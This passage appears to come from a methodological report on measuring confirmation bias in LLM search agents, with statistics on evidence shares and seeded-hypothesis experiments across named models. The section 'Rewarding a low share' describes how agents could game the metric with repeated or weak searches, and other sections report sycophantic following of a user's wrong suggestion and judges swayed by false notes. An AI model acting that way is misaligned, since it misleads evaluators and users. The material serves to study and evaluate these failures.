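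The pool average also depends on how the evaluator scores and weights the documents. In these experiments every document counts equally, so a small, poorly run study has as much influence as a large trial. An automated classifier labeled the direction of each medical study. DeYoung and colleagues found that in the full dataset only 54 percent of study classifications matched those of the reviews that cited them, and they attribute this to the amount of contradictory evidence. Even a perfect estimate of the pool average could therefore point in a different direction from the review's conclusion.

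Finally, the medical and public-agent experiments used only Qwen2.5-32B and OLMo3-7B, which are small by current standards. The order of results still matters for newer models. When Xiao and Yu put a document supporting the wrong answer ahead of one supporting the right answer, Opus 5 gave the wrong answer 26 percentage points more often than with the order reversed, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so 45.5 points more often. But stronger models may well write better queries and choose documents differently, so CESS could improve their results by a quite different amount.

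## What can a share of confirming evidence still get wrong?

Comparing what an agent read with the candidate pool is much more informative than the share of confirming evidence alone, which was 80 percent in the crash case. But the comparison still relies on counting documents, and the count can be misleading even when the evaluator knows the whole pool.

### Weak evidence and repeated evidence

The eight supporting documents may all be weak. Suppose each is a complaint with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, while the two opposing documents are crash logs with a ratio of 1/10 each. If the documents are independent, their ratios multiply:

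1.2⁸ × (1/10)² = 4.30 × 0.01 = 0.043

An investigator who began at even odds should now give the hypothesis a probability of about 4 percent, even though 80 percent of the documents confirm it. The agent's search was arguably good, since it found the two documents that matter most.

An evaluator can account for strength by weighting each document by the absolute value of the logarithm of its ratio, as McKenzie does to compare the diagnosticity of different answers. With base 2 logarithms, each complaint has a weight of 0.26 and each log has a weight of 3.32. The complaints total 2.1 and the logs total 6.6, so only 24 percent of the weight is on the confirming side.

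The hard part is estimating the ratios. Someone has to judge how probable each complaint would be if the update were harmless, and small errors multiply across complaints. If each complaint had a ratio of 2 instead of 1.2, the combined ratio would be 2.56, and the same ten documents would slightly favour the hypothesis. They start to favour it once the ratio for each complaint exceeds about 1.78. Few people could reliably tell a complaint with a ratio of 1.5 from one with a ratio of 2, so an evaluator may have to use rough categories such as "weak" and "strong".

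Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the documents don't copy each other. Suppose the eight supporting documents are news articles that all repeat one technician's blog post, which has a ratio of 3, and the two opposing documents are independent reports with a ratio of 1/2 each. If the news sites would have repeated the post whether or not it was right, the eight articles together also have a ratio of only 3. The ratio for all ten documents is then 3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4, which slightly favors the opposing side.

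| The ten documents | Share confirming | Combined likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Eight complaints at 1.2, two logs at 1/10 | 80% | 0.043 |
| Eight complaints at 2, two logs at 1/10 | 80% | 2.56 |
| Eight independent articles at 3, two reports at 1/2 | 80% | about 1,640 |
| Eight copies of one post at 3, two reports at 1/2 | 80% | 0.75 |

An evaluator who counts each original source once gets one supporting source and two opposing ones, a share of 33 percent. The evaluator must count the pool the same way, or the comparison between the two will be wrong. Xiao and colleagues, whose method allows weights for duplicated sources, require the evaluator to fix the weights in advance, which is sensible because someone who already knows the result could choose which articles to merge. Tracing sources is slow, though, and many articles don't name theirs. Some articles are only partly copies. A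 journalist who repeats the blog post but also tests the update on her own laptop has added evidence, and merging her article with the others would lose it.

### A true hypothesis looks like bias

Suppose an evaluator flags any agent whose share of confirming results reaches 80 percent. If the hypothesis is true and a fair test confirms it 90 percent of the time, a fair agent will average 90 percent and usually be flagged. The table shows how often the rule would flag three agents that each run ten independent tests. The third agent has a false hypothesis and chooses tests that are twice as likely as fair tests to confirm it.

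| Agent | Hypothesis | Chance that a test confirms it | Runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | True | 90% | 93% |
| Fair | False | 30% | 0.2% |
| Biased | False | 60% | 17% |

The rule mostly detects true hypotheses. It flags the fair agent whose hypothesis is true far more often than the biased agent whose hypothesis is false, and no other threshold would make it flag the biased agent more often than the fair one.

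A better approach is to vary the hypothesis and keep the question the same. The evaluator plants "the update caused the crashes" in some runs and "the update is harmless" in others, then calculates the share of the agent's evidence that is against the update in each set. If most of the available evidence is against the update, a fair agent will have about the same high share in both. A biased agent might have 95 percent in the first set and 60 percent in the second, and that gap would reveal the bias whichever hypothesis is true.

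This at least doubles the number of runs, and someone who has only the record of a past search cannot do it. A gap is also not always a fault, since the agent may reasonably trust the user.

### Fair searches that look biased by chance

An agent that picks ten documents at random from a pool with 25 on each side will sometimes get eight or more supporting ones. The number of ways to do so, divided by the number of ways to pick any ten documents, is

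(C(25,8) × C(25,2) + C(25,9) × C(25,1) + C(25,10)) / C(50,10) = about 3.7 percent

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k documents from n. For one run, 3.7 percent may seem small enough to ignore. But among 20 fair runs, the chance that at least one looks this one-sided is about 53 percent.

The reliability of a flag also depends on how common bias is. Suppose a fair agent makes 900 runs and a biased agent, which picks a supporting document two times in three, makes 100. If runs with eight or more supporting documents are flagged, about 33 of the fair runs and 30 of the biased ones will be, so slightly more than half of the flagged runs are fair. Requiring nine would reduce the number of fair runs flagged to about five, but it would catch only about ten of the biased ones.

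Repeating the search works better than moving the threshold. In a single run of ten documents, a fair agent's share typically differs from 50 percent by about 14 percentage points. The average over 25 runs differs by about 3 points, so an agent that averages 67 percent would stand out clearly. However, 25 runs take 25 times as much computing for each question.

The runs must also be independent for this to work. If 25 searches on one question all lean the same way because of an oddity in that question, they are weak evidence of how the agent behaves on other questions. Xiao and colleagues therefore group all runs of a question together when they calculate their margins of error.

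Testing many agents or conditions creates the same problem as testing many runs, so Xiao and Yu require stronger evidence when they make more comparisons. They run an exact test on the questions where two conditions gave different results. This yields a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the condition had no effect. They then apply the Holm correction, which for nine models requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/9, or about 0.006, the next smallest below 0.05/8, and so on. They also require a 95 percent confidence interval that excludes zero.

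Strict rules for counting an effect as detected miss some real effects. In another of Xiao and Yu's experiments, Qwen3-Next was 8 points less likely to abandon a failing line of search when its instructions attributed the earlier work to someone else. The confidence interval, from 0.3 to 15.6 points, excluded zero, but the p-value was 0.056 even before the correction, so they don't count the effect as detected, though it may well be real.

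Xiao and colleagues made no such correction when they compared CESS with simpler shrinkage in 28 settings and found CESS less sensitive to the order of results in ten of them. If the two methods were equally sensitive, chance alone would produce about 1.4 apparent differences, some in each direction. Ten in the same direction are probably not due to luck, but the settings share datasets and models, so they are weaker evidence than ten independent results would be.

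### Stopping at the first confirmation

Suppose an agent draws at random from a very large, evenly split pool and stops as soon as it reads a supporting document.

| Documents read | How often | Share of supporting documents in the run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% |
| 2 | 25% | 50% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 33% |
| 4 or more | 12.5% | 25% or less |

The average share per run is the sum of each share times its frequency:

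1 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 1/8 + 1/4 × 1/16 + ... = ln 2 = about 69 percent

But if the evaluator pools the documents from all the runs, the share is 50 percent. Each run ends with exactly one supporting document and, on average, one opposing document, so 1,000 runs contain 1,000 supporting documents and about 1,000 opposing ones.

An evaluator could not identify the fault from either figure. An agent that always reads ten documents and favours supporting ones when it chooses could also average 69 percent per run, so an evaluator who saw only that average would blame this agent's choice of documents, even though that choice is fair. The pooled figure of 50 percent is exactly what a completely fair agent would produce, so an evaluator who saw only that figure would find nothing wrong.

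Yet this agent ends every search with a supporting document. Even if only one document in ten supported the hypothesis, the agent would need to read ten on average to find one. It could still answer correctly if it weighed everything it had read. But if it treats the last document as decisive, it will always confirm its hypothesis.

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) describes similar behaviour in language models that judge whether another agent completed its task. These judges can run code and inspect files. When the researchers added a false note saying that an expert had already reached a verdict, one way the judges went wrong was to stop investigating at the first sign that the note was right.

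An evaluator can detect this habit in the search record by examining separately how the agent chooses documents and when it stops. For choosing, the evaluator can calculate the share of supporting documents among all the first documents, then among all the second documents, and so on. In the example, this share is 50 percent at every position. For stopping, the evaluator can compare how often the agent continues after a supporting document and after an opposing one. In the example, it never continues after a supporting document and always continues after an opposing one.

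This takes many runs, because each contains only one decision to stop, and only one run in eight reaches a fourth document. The comparison can also be unfair to the agent, which may be right to stop after a supporting document that reproduces the crash on a clean machine and to read on after a vague opposing one. An evaluator would have to compare documents of similar strength, which again requires estimating how strong each document is.

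### When failed runs are longer

Pooling also gives long runs more influence than short ones. In the number game of Jhaveri and colleagues, the failed games are long, at 45 tests each. With the Think-in-Opposites prompt, Qwen3-32B in reasoning mode solved 49 of its 80 games, after 6.4 tests on average, so the 31 failed games supplied about 82 percent of its tests. Its share of positive tests was about 48 percent in solved games and 69 percent in failed ones. The pooled share, 65 percent, mostly reflects the failed games. Weighting the two groups by their number of games would give about 56 percent.

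This can create a link between the share and success that is unrelated to better testing. For example, a model's tests might always be 50 percent positive in the games it solves, which take six tests, and 70 percent positive in the games it fails. If it became better at guessing rules and solved 80 percent of its games instead of 20 percent, its pooled share would fall from 69 to 63 percent. It would look less biased even though its tests in each kind of game had not changed.

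The distortion can also go the other way. With plain instructions, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B had a higher share of positive tests in the games they solved than in those they failed, whether reasoning mode was on or off. For a model with this pattern, solving more games would raise the pooled share.

Pooling runs gives long runs extra weight. Xiao and Yu avoid this when they measure which side an agent's queries favour. They calculate the fraction of queries in each run that returned more documents for one side than for the other, then average across runs, so a run with one query counts as much as a run with six. But averaging by run is vulnerable to biased stopping. This kind of average gave 69 percent in the stopping example because half the runs consisted of a single supporting document.

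Comparing only the first few tests of every run, say the first three, is one way to avoid both problems. But this discards most of the data and doesn't show what an agent does once it is stuck. Runs that end before the third test also need a separate rule. Reporting solved and failed runs separately discards less data, but it doesn't show whether the difference between them comes from the agent's tests or from the difficulty of the games.

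### Deciding what counts as confirming

These calculations assume that someone has labelled each document correctly. The first difficulty is that the agent's hypothesis may change. Suppose the agent in the crash case suspects the update while it reads six documents, five of which blame the update and one the graphics driver. It then suspects the driver and reads four more, three of which blame the driver and one the update. If a document that blames one counts against the other, the share of confirming evidence is 60% for the update, 40% for the driver, and 80% if each document is compared with the hypothesis the agent held when it read it.

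| Hypothesis used for labelling | Confirming documents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The one the agent started with (update) | 6 of 10 | 60% |
| The one it ended with (driver) | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| The one it held when it opened each document | 8 of 10 | 80% |

The last row is the most relevant to bias in gathering, but it requires knowing what the agent suspected at each step. Jhaveri and colleagues have the model state a guess before every test. This may change the search, because an agent that has written down a guess might become more attached to it or more careful. When Xiao and Yu asked agents to state a hypothesis once, before searching, accuracy changed by between -6.0 and +9.5 percentage points depending on the model. Only the largest gain, for GLM-5, was clear enough to pass their test. This is mildly reassuring, but asking at every step could have a larger effect.

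The share also depends on how the evaluator counts documents that contain evidence for both sides. For an agent that opened five supporting documents, two opposing ones and three mixed ones, the share is 71 percent if the evaluator leaves out the mixed documents, 65 percent if each mixed document counts as half for each side, and anywhere from 50 to 80 percent if a judge has to assign each to one side.

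A third label for neutral documents creates a different problem. Stance (which side an author takes) is not the same as evidence, and the most diagnostic documents often take no side. *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* (2026) gives language models a scheme in which a text is neutral if it is unrelated to the topic, too ambiguous, or merely reports information. A judge that followed this scheme would label the two logs in the first example neutral, because a crash log merely reports information. If the evaluator then left out neutral documents, the agent's share would rise from 80 to 100 percent. Asking the judge how surprising a document would be if the hypothesis were false avoids this mistake, but the question is harder and probably produces more errors.

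Language models usually do the labelling, because people are too slow. How often they mislabel evidence depends heavily on the material. The program that classified number triples for Jhaveri and colleagues gave a different label from a person in 1.5 percent of the cases checked, but it only had to apply a stated rule to three numbers. People checked a sample of the documents that Yang and colleagues planted and found that every one took the intended side. Those documents were written to be one-sided, so the result doesn't indicate how well a model would label an ordinary web page. *PolitiSky24* (2025), which covers political posts on the social network Bluesky, reports that models systematically mislabel neutral reporting as support when the wording is positive.

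A one-directional error like this can make a fair agent look biased. If a is the fraction of supporting documents that the judge labels opposing, and b the fraction of opposing documents that it labels supporting, then

measured share = true share × (1 - a) + (1 - true share) × b

If half of the evidence is truly confirming, but 5 percent of confirming items and 20 percent of disconfirming items are misclassified, the measured share of confirming evidence is 57.5 percent. Equal error rates in both directions pull the measured share towards 50 percent, which hides part of any bias. For example, with error rates of 10 percent each, a true share of 80 percent is measured as 74 percent.

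An evaluator can estimate a and b by checking a sample by hand, then solve the formula for the true share. The sample has to come from the same kind of documents and may need several hundred labels for each new topic. The correction also fails if the judge's errors depend on the agent's hypothesis.

A judge that reads a whole search record will probably come across the agent's own remarks that a document "confirms" its suspicion, and these may sway how the judge labels the document. In experiments by Brown and colleagues, a false expert note overturned up to 40 percent of a judge's correct verdicts, and a remark from someone who admitted to having only skimmed the work overturned about 10 percent. Placing the note in the record of the agent's work, instead of in the judge's instructions, roughly halved its effect. These experiments tested verdicts on completed tasks, so the size of the effect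 on labelling documents could be different.

The judge should therefore see only the document and the claim, without the agent's hypothesis, comments or answer. This sometimes removes context the judge needs. For example, it can't label a log that lists crashes by machine number without a list of which machines had the update, so the evaluator has to supply such facts separately.

Xiao and Yu don't need a judge because a program writes the documents and records which candidate each one supports. These labels are reliable, but the documents are typically only 17 or 18 words long, and the two sides use different vocabularies by design. Real documents about a software update are longer, and both sides use the same words.

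### Rewarding a low share

If developers reward agents for a low share of confirming evidence, agents can lower it without searching any better. In the number game, a model that guesses "all even" could propose 1-3-5, learn that it doesn't fit the rule, and propose it again on every second turn. Each repeat counts as a negative test but gives the model no new information. The model's ratio of negative to positive tests would be about 1, which would make it look less biased than any of the eleven models that Jhaveri and colleagues tested with plain instructions.

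An agent that reads documents can do something similar. In the crash case, it could search for "update is safe" at the end and open six opposing documents, which would lower its share of confirming evidence from 80 to 50 percent. If each document had a likelihood ratio of 0.95, the six together would lower the odds of its hypothesis by only about a quarter. The agent could also choose those documents because they were too weak to change its answer.

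Even without a reward, the measure can improve when the search does not. The Dual-Goal prompt raised Qwen3-8B's ratio from 0.35 to 0.57 with reasoning mode off. The model had solved five games with plain instructions, four of them after some testing. It solved six with the prompt, but all with its opening guess, so the additional negative tests didn't help it solve any of them. In Xiao and Yu's experiments, telling MiniMax M2.5 to look for disconfirming evidence made it open opposing documents more often but answer less accurately.

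Neither study rewarded a model for a low share of confirming evidence. The fine-tuning by Jhaveri and colleagues lowered the share of positive tests, but it did so by training models to imitate proposals made with the Think-in-Opposites prompt. It seems fairly safe to predict that rewarding a low share would lead models to make searches only to lower it, because repeating an old test or opening a weak document is much easier than thinking of a test that could refute a good guess.

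Developers could reward correct answers instead, and keep the share as a check outside training. But they know the correct answer to only some questions, and an agent's first guess can be right by luck. They could also give credit only for searches that might have changed the agent's answer. That would exclude the repeated triple and most of the weak documents, but someone would again have to estimate how strong each piece of evidence could have been.

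## At which step does the opposing evidence drop out?

An evaluator can see at which step a search goes wrong by changing only the seeded hypothesis and keeping the question, documents and budget the same. In the crash case, the user would start out suspecting the update in some runs and suspecting nothing in others. The evaluator would then compare how often the agent in each set of runs finds, opens and acts on the evidence that clears the update.

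The evaluator doesn't have to decide how much confirming evidence is too much, because the agent's runs without the suggestion serve as the baseline. If the documents that clear the update are rare, or the search tool ranks them badly, both sets of runs will miss them more often. The evaluator still needs enough runs to tell a real difference from chance.

Psychologists have long used this design. Snyder and Swann (1978), in *Hypothesis-Testing Processes in Social Interaction*, told 58 students that they would interview a stranger, and had each of them choose 12 questions from the same list of 26. Some students had to find out whether the stranger was an extrovert, and the others whether she was an introvert. Those testing for an extrovert chose more of the questions one would normally ask a known extrovert, and those testing for an introvert did the reverse. The results were not noticeably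 different when students believed that the extrovert or introvert description came from the stranger's own personality test than when they had no reason to think it was true. In later experiments, students still showed this preference when told that only 7 of the 30 members of the stranger's sorority were extroverts, and when offered $25 for the most informative set of questions.

The experiment shows that the hypothesis changed the students' choices, but not that it made those choices worse. Asking questions suited to extroverts to find an extrovert is a positive test, which can be sensible. To find out whether a hypothesis did harm, an evaluator also needs questions with known answers.

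### One question asked in four ways

Xiao and Yu ran this comparison on questions about invented people and events, so the models couldn't answer from memory. For each of 200 questions, a program wrote and labelled three short documents that support the right answer, three that support a wrong one, and some unrelated ones.

In one question, the agent has to identify who wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables. The right answer is Dagny Vantiel, and the wrong candidate is Maren Corvane. The documents supporting Vantiel are firsthand records from the time, while those supporting Corvane are later attributions, so a careful reader has a reason to prefer Vantiel. The agent gets one of four versions of the question.

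| Version | What the agent receives |
|---|---|
| No seed | The question alone |
| Wrong seed | The question, and a user who believes the answer is Maren Corvane but isn't sure and asks the agent to check |
| Correct seed | The same remark, with Dagny Vantiel's name |
| Own guess | The question, and a request to state an initial hypothesis in one sentence before searching |

The agent then has eight tool calls for searching and opening documents. Suppose the user has named Corvane and the agent searches for "Maren Corvane Tannerholt Meridian Tables". The tool returns at most three documents, and three documents support Corvane, so they could fill the list and leave out the records that name Vantiel. If the agent leaves Corvane's name out of the query, the list may contain documents for both candidates, but the agent may open only those for Corvane. Or it may open documents for both and still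 answer "Maren Corvane".

To separate these failures, Xiao and Yu record whether at least one document supporting the right answer surfaced, whether the agent opened at least one, and whether its final answer was right. They then subtract the rate with the wrong seed from the rate with no seed. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, opposing evidence surfaced in 152 of 200 runs without a seed and in 41 of 200 with the wrong one:

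drop in surfacing = 76% - 20.5% = 55.5 percentage points

The runs without a seed were essential for checking whether the seed had biased the search. Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 never saw any opposing evidence in about a quarter of its runs with the wrong seed, and it missed that evidence just as often without a seed. Every model whose results Xiao and Yu could use saw opposing evidence in 75 to 80 percent of its runs without a seed, so the limit probably comes from the documents and the search tool.

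### Where each model lost the evidence

Xiao and Yu tested ten models but left out Anthropic's Fable 5 because too many of its responses were missing. For the other nine, the table shows how many percentage points each figure fell with the wrong seed. A negative number means the figure rose slightly. The last column instead gives the percentage of runs that still ended with the wrong candidate after the agent opened opposing evidence, first without a seed and then with the wrong one.

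| Model | Loss of accuracy | Drop in surfacing | Drop in opening | Wrong candidate after opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 | 19% → 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 | 1% → 0% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 | 2% → 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 23% → 45% |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 1% → 25% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 5% → 18% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | -1.0 | 0.0 | -1.5 | 0% → 0% |
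| Sonnet 5 | -2.0 | -1.0 | -1.5 | 1% → 1% |
| Opus 5 | -2.0 | -2.0 | -0.5 | 0% → 0% |

For Luna and Sol, the opposing evidence dropped out at the search step. When a search did return an opposing document, they nearly always opened it, and Sol never gave the wrong candidate after doing so. The 66 runs in which Sol opened opposing evidence despite the wrong seed may have been on easier questions, so they don't show that it would always have answered correctly if it had seen both sides.

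Qwen3-Next lost opposing evidence mostly by not opening it when it appeared in the search results. Without a seed, it opened opposing evidence in 116 of the 151 runs where some appeared, or 77 percent. With the wrong seed, it did so in 51 of 132, or 39 percent. The number of runs where opposing evidence appeared but was not opened rose from 35 to 81, which accounts for 23 points of the 32.5-point drop in runs that opened any. The other 9.5 points match the drop in runs where such evidence appeared.

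MiniMax M2.5 opened opposing evidence in 135 of its 200 runs with the wrong seed, but still answered with the user's candidate in 45 percent of those 135. The wrong seed reduced the number of runs in which it opened opposing evidence by 14. Even if that turned 14 right answers into wrong ones, it would explain only 7 of the 21.5 points. GLM-5 and Haiku 4.5 lost almost no opposing evidence before the final answer. An evaluator who checked only which documents these two models found and opened would see no effect of the hypothesis. They fail when weighing the evidence, which Jhaveri and colleagues distinguish from bias during exploration.

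Agents can also fail to use evidence that has reached them outside tests with planted answers. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined failed runs of agents on long tasks. In 68 of those runs, evidence against the agent's mistake was present before the mistake's effects showed, but the agents acted on it in only seven.

The wrong seed had no detectable effect on Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5. The results make an average effect larger than 5 points in either direction unlikely for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 5, but fall just short of doing so for Sonnet 5. In the six models that lost accuracy, most of the loss came from confident or leaning answers for the wrong candidate. Refusals to choose rose by at most 4.6 points.

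Xiao and Yu also label each affected model by the earliest step with a detected drop of at least 20 points. A model with no such drop counts as failing after opening. The labels stay the same for any cut-off from 10 to 30 points, but at 5 points Qwen3-Next would count as failing at the search step and MiniMax at the opening step. The sizes of the drops are more informative than the labels because the comparison itself doesn't depend on a cut-off.

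A drop in surfacing can also have more than one cause. Luna may have written queries that favoured the user's candidate, or it may have stopped searching once it found support. Xiao and colleagues' stopping experiment separated choice from stopping by controlling each in turn, whereas Xiao and Yu left both to the agent. Luna's queries seem to explain much of the drop. With no seed, an average of 40 percent of its queries in a run returned more documents for the wrong candidate than for the right one, compared with 84 percent with the wrong seed.

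### Does it help to tell the agent to look for opposing evidence?

If agents fail at different steps, the same advice may not help all of them. Xiao and Yu added one of two instructions to the wrong-seed runs of six models. The first was to search explicitly for evidence against the leading hypothesis before answering. The second was to open at least one source for each candidate answer the agent had seen. The table shows the change, in percentage points, from the wrong-seed runs without either instruction.

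| Model | Search against: opening | Search against: accuracy | Open both sides: opening | Open both sides: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +34.0 | +30.0 | +20.0 | +16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +39.5 | +40.0 | +21.0 | +21.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | +22.5 | +23.0 | +4.0 | +1.5 |
| GLM-5 | +1.5 | +30.1 | +0.5 | +11.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +7.0 | -10.5 | +4.0 | -12.5 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | +0.5 | -1.0 | -1.0 | -2.0 |

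For Luna, Sol and Qwen3-Next, the instruction to search against the hypothesis worked roughly as hoped. Sol recovered 40 of the 42 points it had lost, and its accuracy rose almost exactly in step with how often it opened opposing evidence. The instruction to open documents on both sides helped less, perhaps because it covers only candidates the agent has already seen. An agent whose searches have found only Maren Corvane can follow it by opening one document about her.

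Qwen3-Next is more puzzling. It lost its evidence mainly by not opening documents, yet an instruction to open documents on both sides barely changed its accuracy, while the instruction to search helped a lot. A developer who knows the step at which an agent fails apparently still can't tell which instruction will fix it.

GLM-5 gained 30.1 points although it opened opposing evidence about as often as before. It had already been opening that evidence in nearly every run where the evidence surfaced, so the instruction must have changed something else, presumably how the model weighed what it had read or how readily it committed to an answer. The gain is larger than the 21.2 points GLM-5 had lost with the wrong seed. GLM-5 refused to choose in about a fifth of its runs even without a seed, and the instruction may have reduced those refusals as well. Xiao and Yu didn't try the instructions on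 runs without a seed, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from undoing the seed's effect.

MiniMax opened more opposing evidence and became 10.5 points less accurate (the margin of error puts the drop between about 4 and 17 points). Xiao and Yu don't explain this. MiniMax may sometimes have already settled on the right answer when it followed the instruction. Its leading hypothesis would then have been Dagny Vantiel, and the opposing evidence would have been the documents supporting Maren Corvane.

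Xiao and Yu call these tests exploratory, but they still show that agents that open more opposing evidence don't reliably give better answers, and that the same sentence in a prompt can help one model and harm another.

A similar prompt also helps people only partly. In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) assigned people to search for either the health benefits or the health risks of caffeine. The two groups' average beliefs then differed by 1.67 points on a seven-point scale. When the researchers asked people before the search to consider how the opposite search might change their beliefs, the difference fell to 0.87 points, though the prompt didn't give them the results that the opposite search would have returned.

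### Slanted searches that hardly changed the verdict

The losses of Luna and Sol suggest that a slanted search leads to a wrong answer, but it mostly didn't in the system that Bakke and Heggelund (2025) studied in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*. That system checks claims in several fixed steps. A language model first writes an imaginary fact-checking article about the claim, and the system uses that text to search a large store of sentences from the web. It then turns the evidence into questions and answers and bases its verdict on them.

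For each of 500 claims, Bakke and Heggelund told the model to write imaginary articles that supported the claim, refuted it, or were balanced. One claim was that Sean Connery had written to Steve Jobs refusing to appear in an Apple commercial. The model wrote that a biography of Jobs had revealed an offer to Connery when it was told to support the claim, and called the story a popular myth when it was told to refute it.

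The researchers compared the evidence that these texts retrieved by dividing the number of documents found by both searches by the number found by either. This ratio was 0.42 for the supporting and refuting articles. The two lists had more in common than the researchers suggest when they describe about half of the documents as unique to each slant. If the lists were equally long, a ratio of 0.42 means that about 59 percent of each list also appeared in the other.

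The verdicts changed much less. With supporting articles, the system judged 32.4 percent of the claims supported, compared with 28.4 percent in its normal form. With refuting articles, no verdict category's share changed by more than 0.8 percentage points. These are net changes, so claims that moved in opposite directions could cancel out. In one example, four versions of the system gave the same claim three different verdicts, but Bakke and Heggelund chose that example because the verdicts differed.

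The supporting slant was also weaker than intended. The model refused to write at least one of the supporting articles for 94 of the 500 claims, but refused to write refuting articles for only two. For example, it declined to support the claim that 5G causes COVID-19. The experiment used a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and a larger one might refuse less often or write more persuasive articles.

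The fact-checking system probably resisted the slant for reasons that don't apply to Luna. It retrieved up to 5,000 documents per claim before narrowing them down, so it had a good chance of finding the decisive evidence however the search was worded. Luna saw at most three documents per query. The slant also entered the fact-checking system only through the search text, while an agent that has read the user's suggestion still has it in context when it chooses which documents to open and when it answers.

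The choice of search strongly affects people, who read far fewer results than the fact-checking system. Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned 1,658 people to one of two opposite Google searches on six topics, such as "Nuclear energy is good" and "Nuclear energy is bad". On every topic, participants' later beliefs leaned towards the search they were given, by 0.29 to 1.39 standard deviations.

In a separate test, 251 people all saw the same search results but were led to think they were for "benefits", "risks" or both. Their beliefs did not differ detectably between the groups, so the effect seems to have come from the results rather than the wording of the search. The same control would work well on agents. An evaluator could give the agent identical result lists after a slanted query and after a neutral one, and any remaining difference in its answers would have to arise after the search.

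### The order of the results

An agent can also miss opposing evidence without a starting hypothesis. To test the effect of result order, Xiao and Yu gave the agent three tool calls and no seed, and swapped the positions of two documents, one supporting the wrong candidate and one supporting the right candidate. Putting the wrong candidate's document first raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points in GLM-5 and by up to 66 points in MiniMax M2.5. They detected the effect in nine of the ten models and couldn't determine its direction in Fable 5. The effect in GLM-5 was small partly because the model refused to choose in 89 percent of these runs.

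Document order also affected Opus 5, although the wrong seed hadn't. When the wrong candidate's document came first, Opus 5 gave the wrong answer in 43 percent of the 142 runs where it didn't open the right candidate's document, and in none of the 58 runs where it did. Its resistance to a user's wrong suggestion may therefore depend on having eight tool calls, so the seeded comparison is worth repeating with three.

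When the agents received all the evidence in full at the start, its order detectably affected only Qwen3-Next, by 7.5 points. This suggests order matters mainly because it affects what an agent reads, although the two set-ups differ in other ways too. Order doesn't always matter, even for agents that work from ranked lists. In *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context* (2026), changing which documents an agent received steered its decisions, but changing only their order did not.

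### Trusting the user

*BASIL* (2025), a study of sycophancy in language models, treats a user's stated belief as evidence. Whether an agent should follow a suggestion depends on how often users are right. For Luna, Xiao and Yu found that a correct seed raised accuracy by 30.5 points and a wrong one lowered it by 43.5. If the user is right with probability q, then

expected change in accuracy = 30.5 × q - 43.5 × (1 - q)

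This is positive when q is above about 59 percent. So suggestions would improve Luna's answers overall if users were right two times in three, even though Luna checks them badly.

However, trust in the user is a better excuse for the agent's final answer than for its search. The user asked the agent to check, and an agent that looks only for documents about the person the user named hasn't done that, no matter how reliable the user is. Opus 5 did no worse when the user was wrong, so an agent can take account of suggestions without being misled by bad ones.

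BASIL separates trust from sycophancy by comparing three versions of a question: one with no opinion, one with a third party's opinion, and one with the user's. A shift caused by the third party's opinion can't be sycophancy, so any additional shift caused by the user's opinion is a sign of it. *FramingQA* (2026) builds the right or wrong answer into the question, without anyone expressing a belief. Both ideas would be easy to add to the seeded comparison. In the crash case, the evaluator could attribute the suspicion to a colleague, to the user, or to nobody, as in "Did the update cause the rise in crashes?"

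The wrong-seed version also differs from the no-seed version in more than the hypothesis, because it adds a name, an admission of doubt and a request to check. The wrong-seed and correct-seed versions differ only in the name, so comparing them directly would isolate its effect. For Luna, the two reported effects imply that accuracy differs by about 74 points between these two versions.

### Repeating the user's words

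Luna's queries contained the wrong candidate's name 14 percent of the time without a seed and 79 percent with a wrong seed. For Sol, the figures were 15 and 68 percent. Luna may have been biased toward the user's answer, or it may only have copied the name into its queries, which is enough to skew a keyword search.

A measure used in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) traces each piece of a query to the user's question, an earlier query, a retrieved document or none of these. It could show how much the agent copies, but not why it copied the name. To test whether the name keeps documents out of the results, an evaluator could delete it from Luna's recorded queries and run them again. This is easy here because the tool always returns the same list for the same query. If the missing documents then appeared, the name would be the cause. A search tool that matched the meaning of a query might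 also reduce the loss, since it might return documents about both candidates.

Copying is arguably one way the bias operates, because the agent still misses evidence due to the hypothesis it started with, whether or not it has anything like a preference. The distinction between copying and preference matters more for predicting what the agent will do elsewhere. When the suggestion contains no distinctive words, an agent that only copies names should search fairly, but one that prefers the suggested answer should still favor that answer.

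### Short documents and missing answers

Surfacing and opening overlap in these experiments. A result list shows each document's title and first nine words, about half of a typical document, so it may already reveal which candidate an unopened document supports. In some of Qwen3-Next's 81 runs with surfaced but unopened evidence, Dagny Vantiel's name could have appeared in the list without the model acting on it. Those failures would be closer to MiniMax's than they appear from the numbers.

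Real evidence is rarely this short or this evenly balanced, so the drops measured in artificial worlds are poor predictors of how often an agent will miss evidence on the web. Studies closer to ordinary use have so far been less precise about where the problem arises. *DeepTRACE* (2025) audited deep research systems that were publicly available in August 2025 and found that between 54.7 and 94.8 percent of answers were one-sided, depending on the system. It examined only finished answers and their sources, so its results don't show whether a slanted query or a neglected document was responsible. *LLM-as-an-Investigator* (2026) includes paired tests in which users make plausible but misleading suggestions during technical troubleshooting, much like the crash case. But to measure the loss at each step with real documents, someone would first have to label the evidence on each side.

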